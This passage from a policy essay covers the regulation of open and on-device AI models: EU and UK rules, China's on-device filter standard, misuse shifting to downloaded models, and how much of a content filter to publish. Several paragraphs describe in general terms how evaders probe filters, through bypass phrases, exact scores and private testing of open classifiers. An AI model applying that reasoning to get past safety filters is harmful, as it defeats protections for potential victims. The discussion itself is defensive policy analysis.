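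The second reading seems better for ordinary developers, because nobody can prevent every later change to a file. But it leaves a gap if a developer knows that people routinely add such modules and does nothing to make this harder. The duty to correct reported misuse might then apply, though correction could mean little more than publishing a safer version. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft, and developers of open models should press for the final text to address modules clearly.

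A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models may escape some of the basic obligations, but not the extra ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. Those developers must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is

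operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and falls below the line. Image models are usually far smaller. The extra duties therefore concern help with weapons more than fake nude pictures.

Criminal law can reach people whom a duty on providers does not cover. In June 2026, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on new rules against child sexual abuse. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that these rules cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. An adapted system can include an altered open model. The deal still needs formal adoption, and member states then have to write the rules into their own law.

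The UK has also made it an offence to make or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, according to the Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The police can enforce this kind of offence without anyone monitoring the output, provided they can find whoever made or supplied the tool.

### China's rules for models on a device

China's GB/T 45654-2025 has the most specific rules for models that run on the user's device. Section 6.7 requires the service provider to include a security module that checks generated content with keyword lists or similar technology. The module must keep safety logs, and the system must be able to upload them when the device is online or let someone export them locally. The provider must also regularly update the keyword lists and security settings when the device is online.

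Suppose a phone maker builds a small diet assistant into its phones. When the owner first uses it, the phone must activate the service through an official channel. If the owner then takes the phone on a two-week hike with no signal, the filter keeps working, but with an old list. If someone finds a phrase that gets past the filter during the hike, the phone receives the fix only when it reconnects. The provider must repair security weaknesses promptly, for instance by sending a patch, and must repeatedly remind owners who haven't installed a major model update for a long time.

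These rules show that a device can run a filter without a permanent connection, but they have two weaknesses. A keyword list is enough to comply, though it would miss much harmful advice. The logs of flagged answers are also a privacy risk. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires the system to keep them, but section 6.7 doesn't specify for how long, or who may read an uploaded log. Owners who chose a model that runs on their phone for privacy may not expect the phone to keep this record.

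The rules also assume that a provider stays in contact with the device. A person who downloads a model from a public library and runs it with free software has no official channel for activating it and nobody to send updates. The standard's definition of a service provider ends in "etc.", so an official could perhaps stretch it to cover a developer that only publishes parameters, but that developer would find section 6.7 very hard to follow. In practice, the section regulates assistants that come with phones, cars and computers.

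### Whether misuse moves to open models

Supporters of open models value them partly because people can use them without being monitored. Someone can ask about an abusive partner or a relapse into bulimia without a company storing the question. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own premises. Small companies can build products without depending on a large competitor, and Burmese speakers can adapt a filter that a foreign provider has no commercial reason to fix.

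Researchers also need open models, for instance to build probes, and many of the filters that academics have tested are themselves open models. A law that made publishing such models too risky would leave most research on filters to the companies that sell them.

Critics reply that a rule for hosted services alone simply moves misuse elsewhere. How serious this is depends on how many people switch. If r is the share of attempts that hosted services stop, and d is the share of those that succeed later on a downloaded model, then the share of all attempts that still succeeds is

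(1 − r) + r × d

If r is 95% and d is 10%, about 15% of attempts succeed. If d is 80%, 81% succeed, so the rule achieves little.

Nobody knows the true value of d. It is usually impossible to tell from a harmful picture which model made it, and nobody logs what people generate on home computers, so there is no reliable count of how much harmful content comes from open models. The categories also overlap. A nudifier site may run on an open model, so the same picture could be counted under the open model or under the site, depending on whether the count is by model or by place of use.

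The available figures show that a great deal of misuse happens on hosted services. The nudifier sites drew 38 million visits in a month, even though anyone with the right skills and hardware could have run an image model at home. Grok's users also relied on a hosted service to undress people in images. This suggests that convenience matters to most users and that many would give up if the easy tools disappeared. It is weak evidence about what the most determined users would do, since they had no need to switch while the sites were open.

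The value of rules for hosts also depends on the type of harm. If 90% of the people who would have made fake nude images of a classmate give up, that prevents nine tenths of the victims' suffering. For biological weapons, a single capable group that switches to a downloaded model could cause the whole harm. Rules for hosts are therefore worth having against nudifiers even if some people get around them, but the developer of a model that could give serious help with weapons should build safeguards into the training data or not publish the model.

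### Publishing a filter's rules

A provider could also open up its filter by publishing its written policy, thresholds, keyword lists or the classifier itself. These disclosures would differ in how much they help critics and people trying to evade the filter.

A written policy helps critics most. For example, a charity for people with eating disorders could use it to check whether the diet chatbot's filter treats questions about recovery as harmful, and complain before anyone is wrongly blocked. People trying to evade the filter learn little from the policy, because they generally already know that the provider doesn't want to help them. Microsoft's severity levels and the suicide protocols that SB 243 requires are already public.

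Knowing that a filter acts at a score of 0.5 is useful only to someone who can see the scores. An auditor should have both the threshold and the scores, but a public service that returned exact scores would let evaders see which changes of wording bring a request closer to passing.

Researchers ran downloadable filters themselves and found that the filters miss more harmful content in long conversations and in Southeast Asian languages. People who want to evade a filter can look for its weaknesses in the same way, privately and with no account for the provider to suspend. A provider that uses a public filter can reduce this risk by adding a second, private check that makes different mistakes. For small companies that can't afford to build their own filter, the benefits of a public one outweigh the risks, because the usual alternative is a weaker filter or none.

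Keyword lists and test questions should stay private. Users who can read a keyword list know which words to avoid. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. A provider can still publish its error rates and let an auditor confirm them on the private questions.
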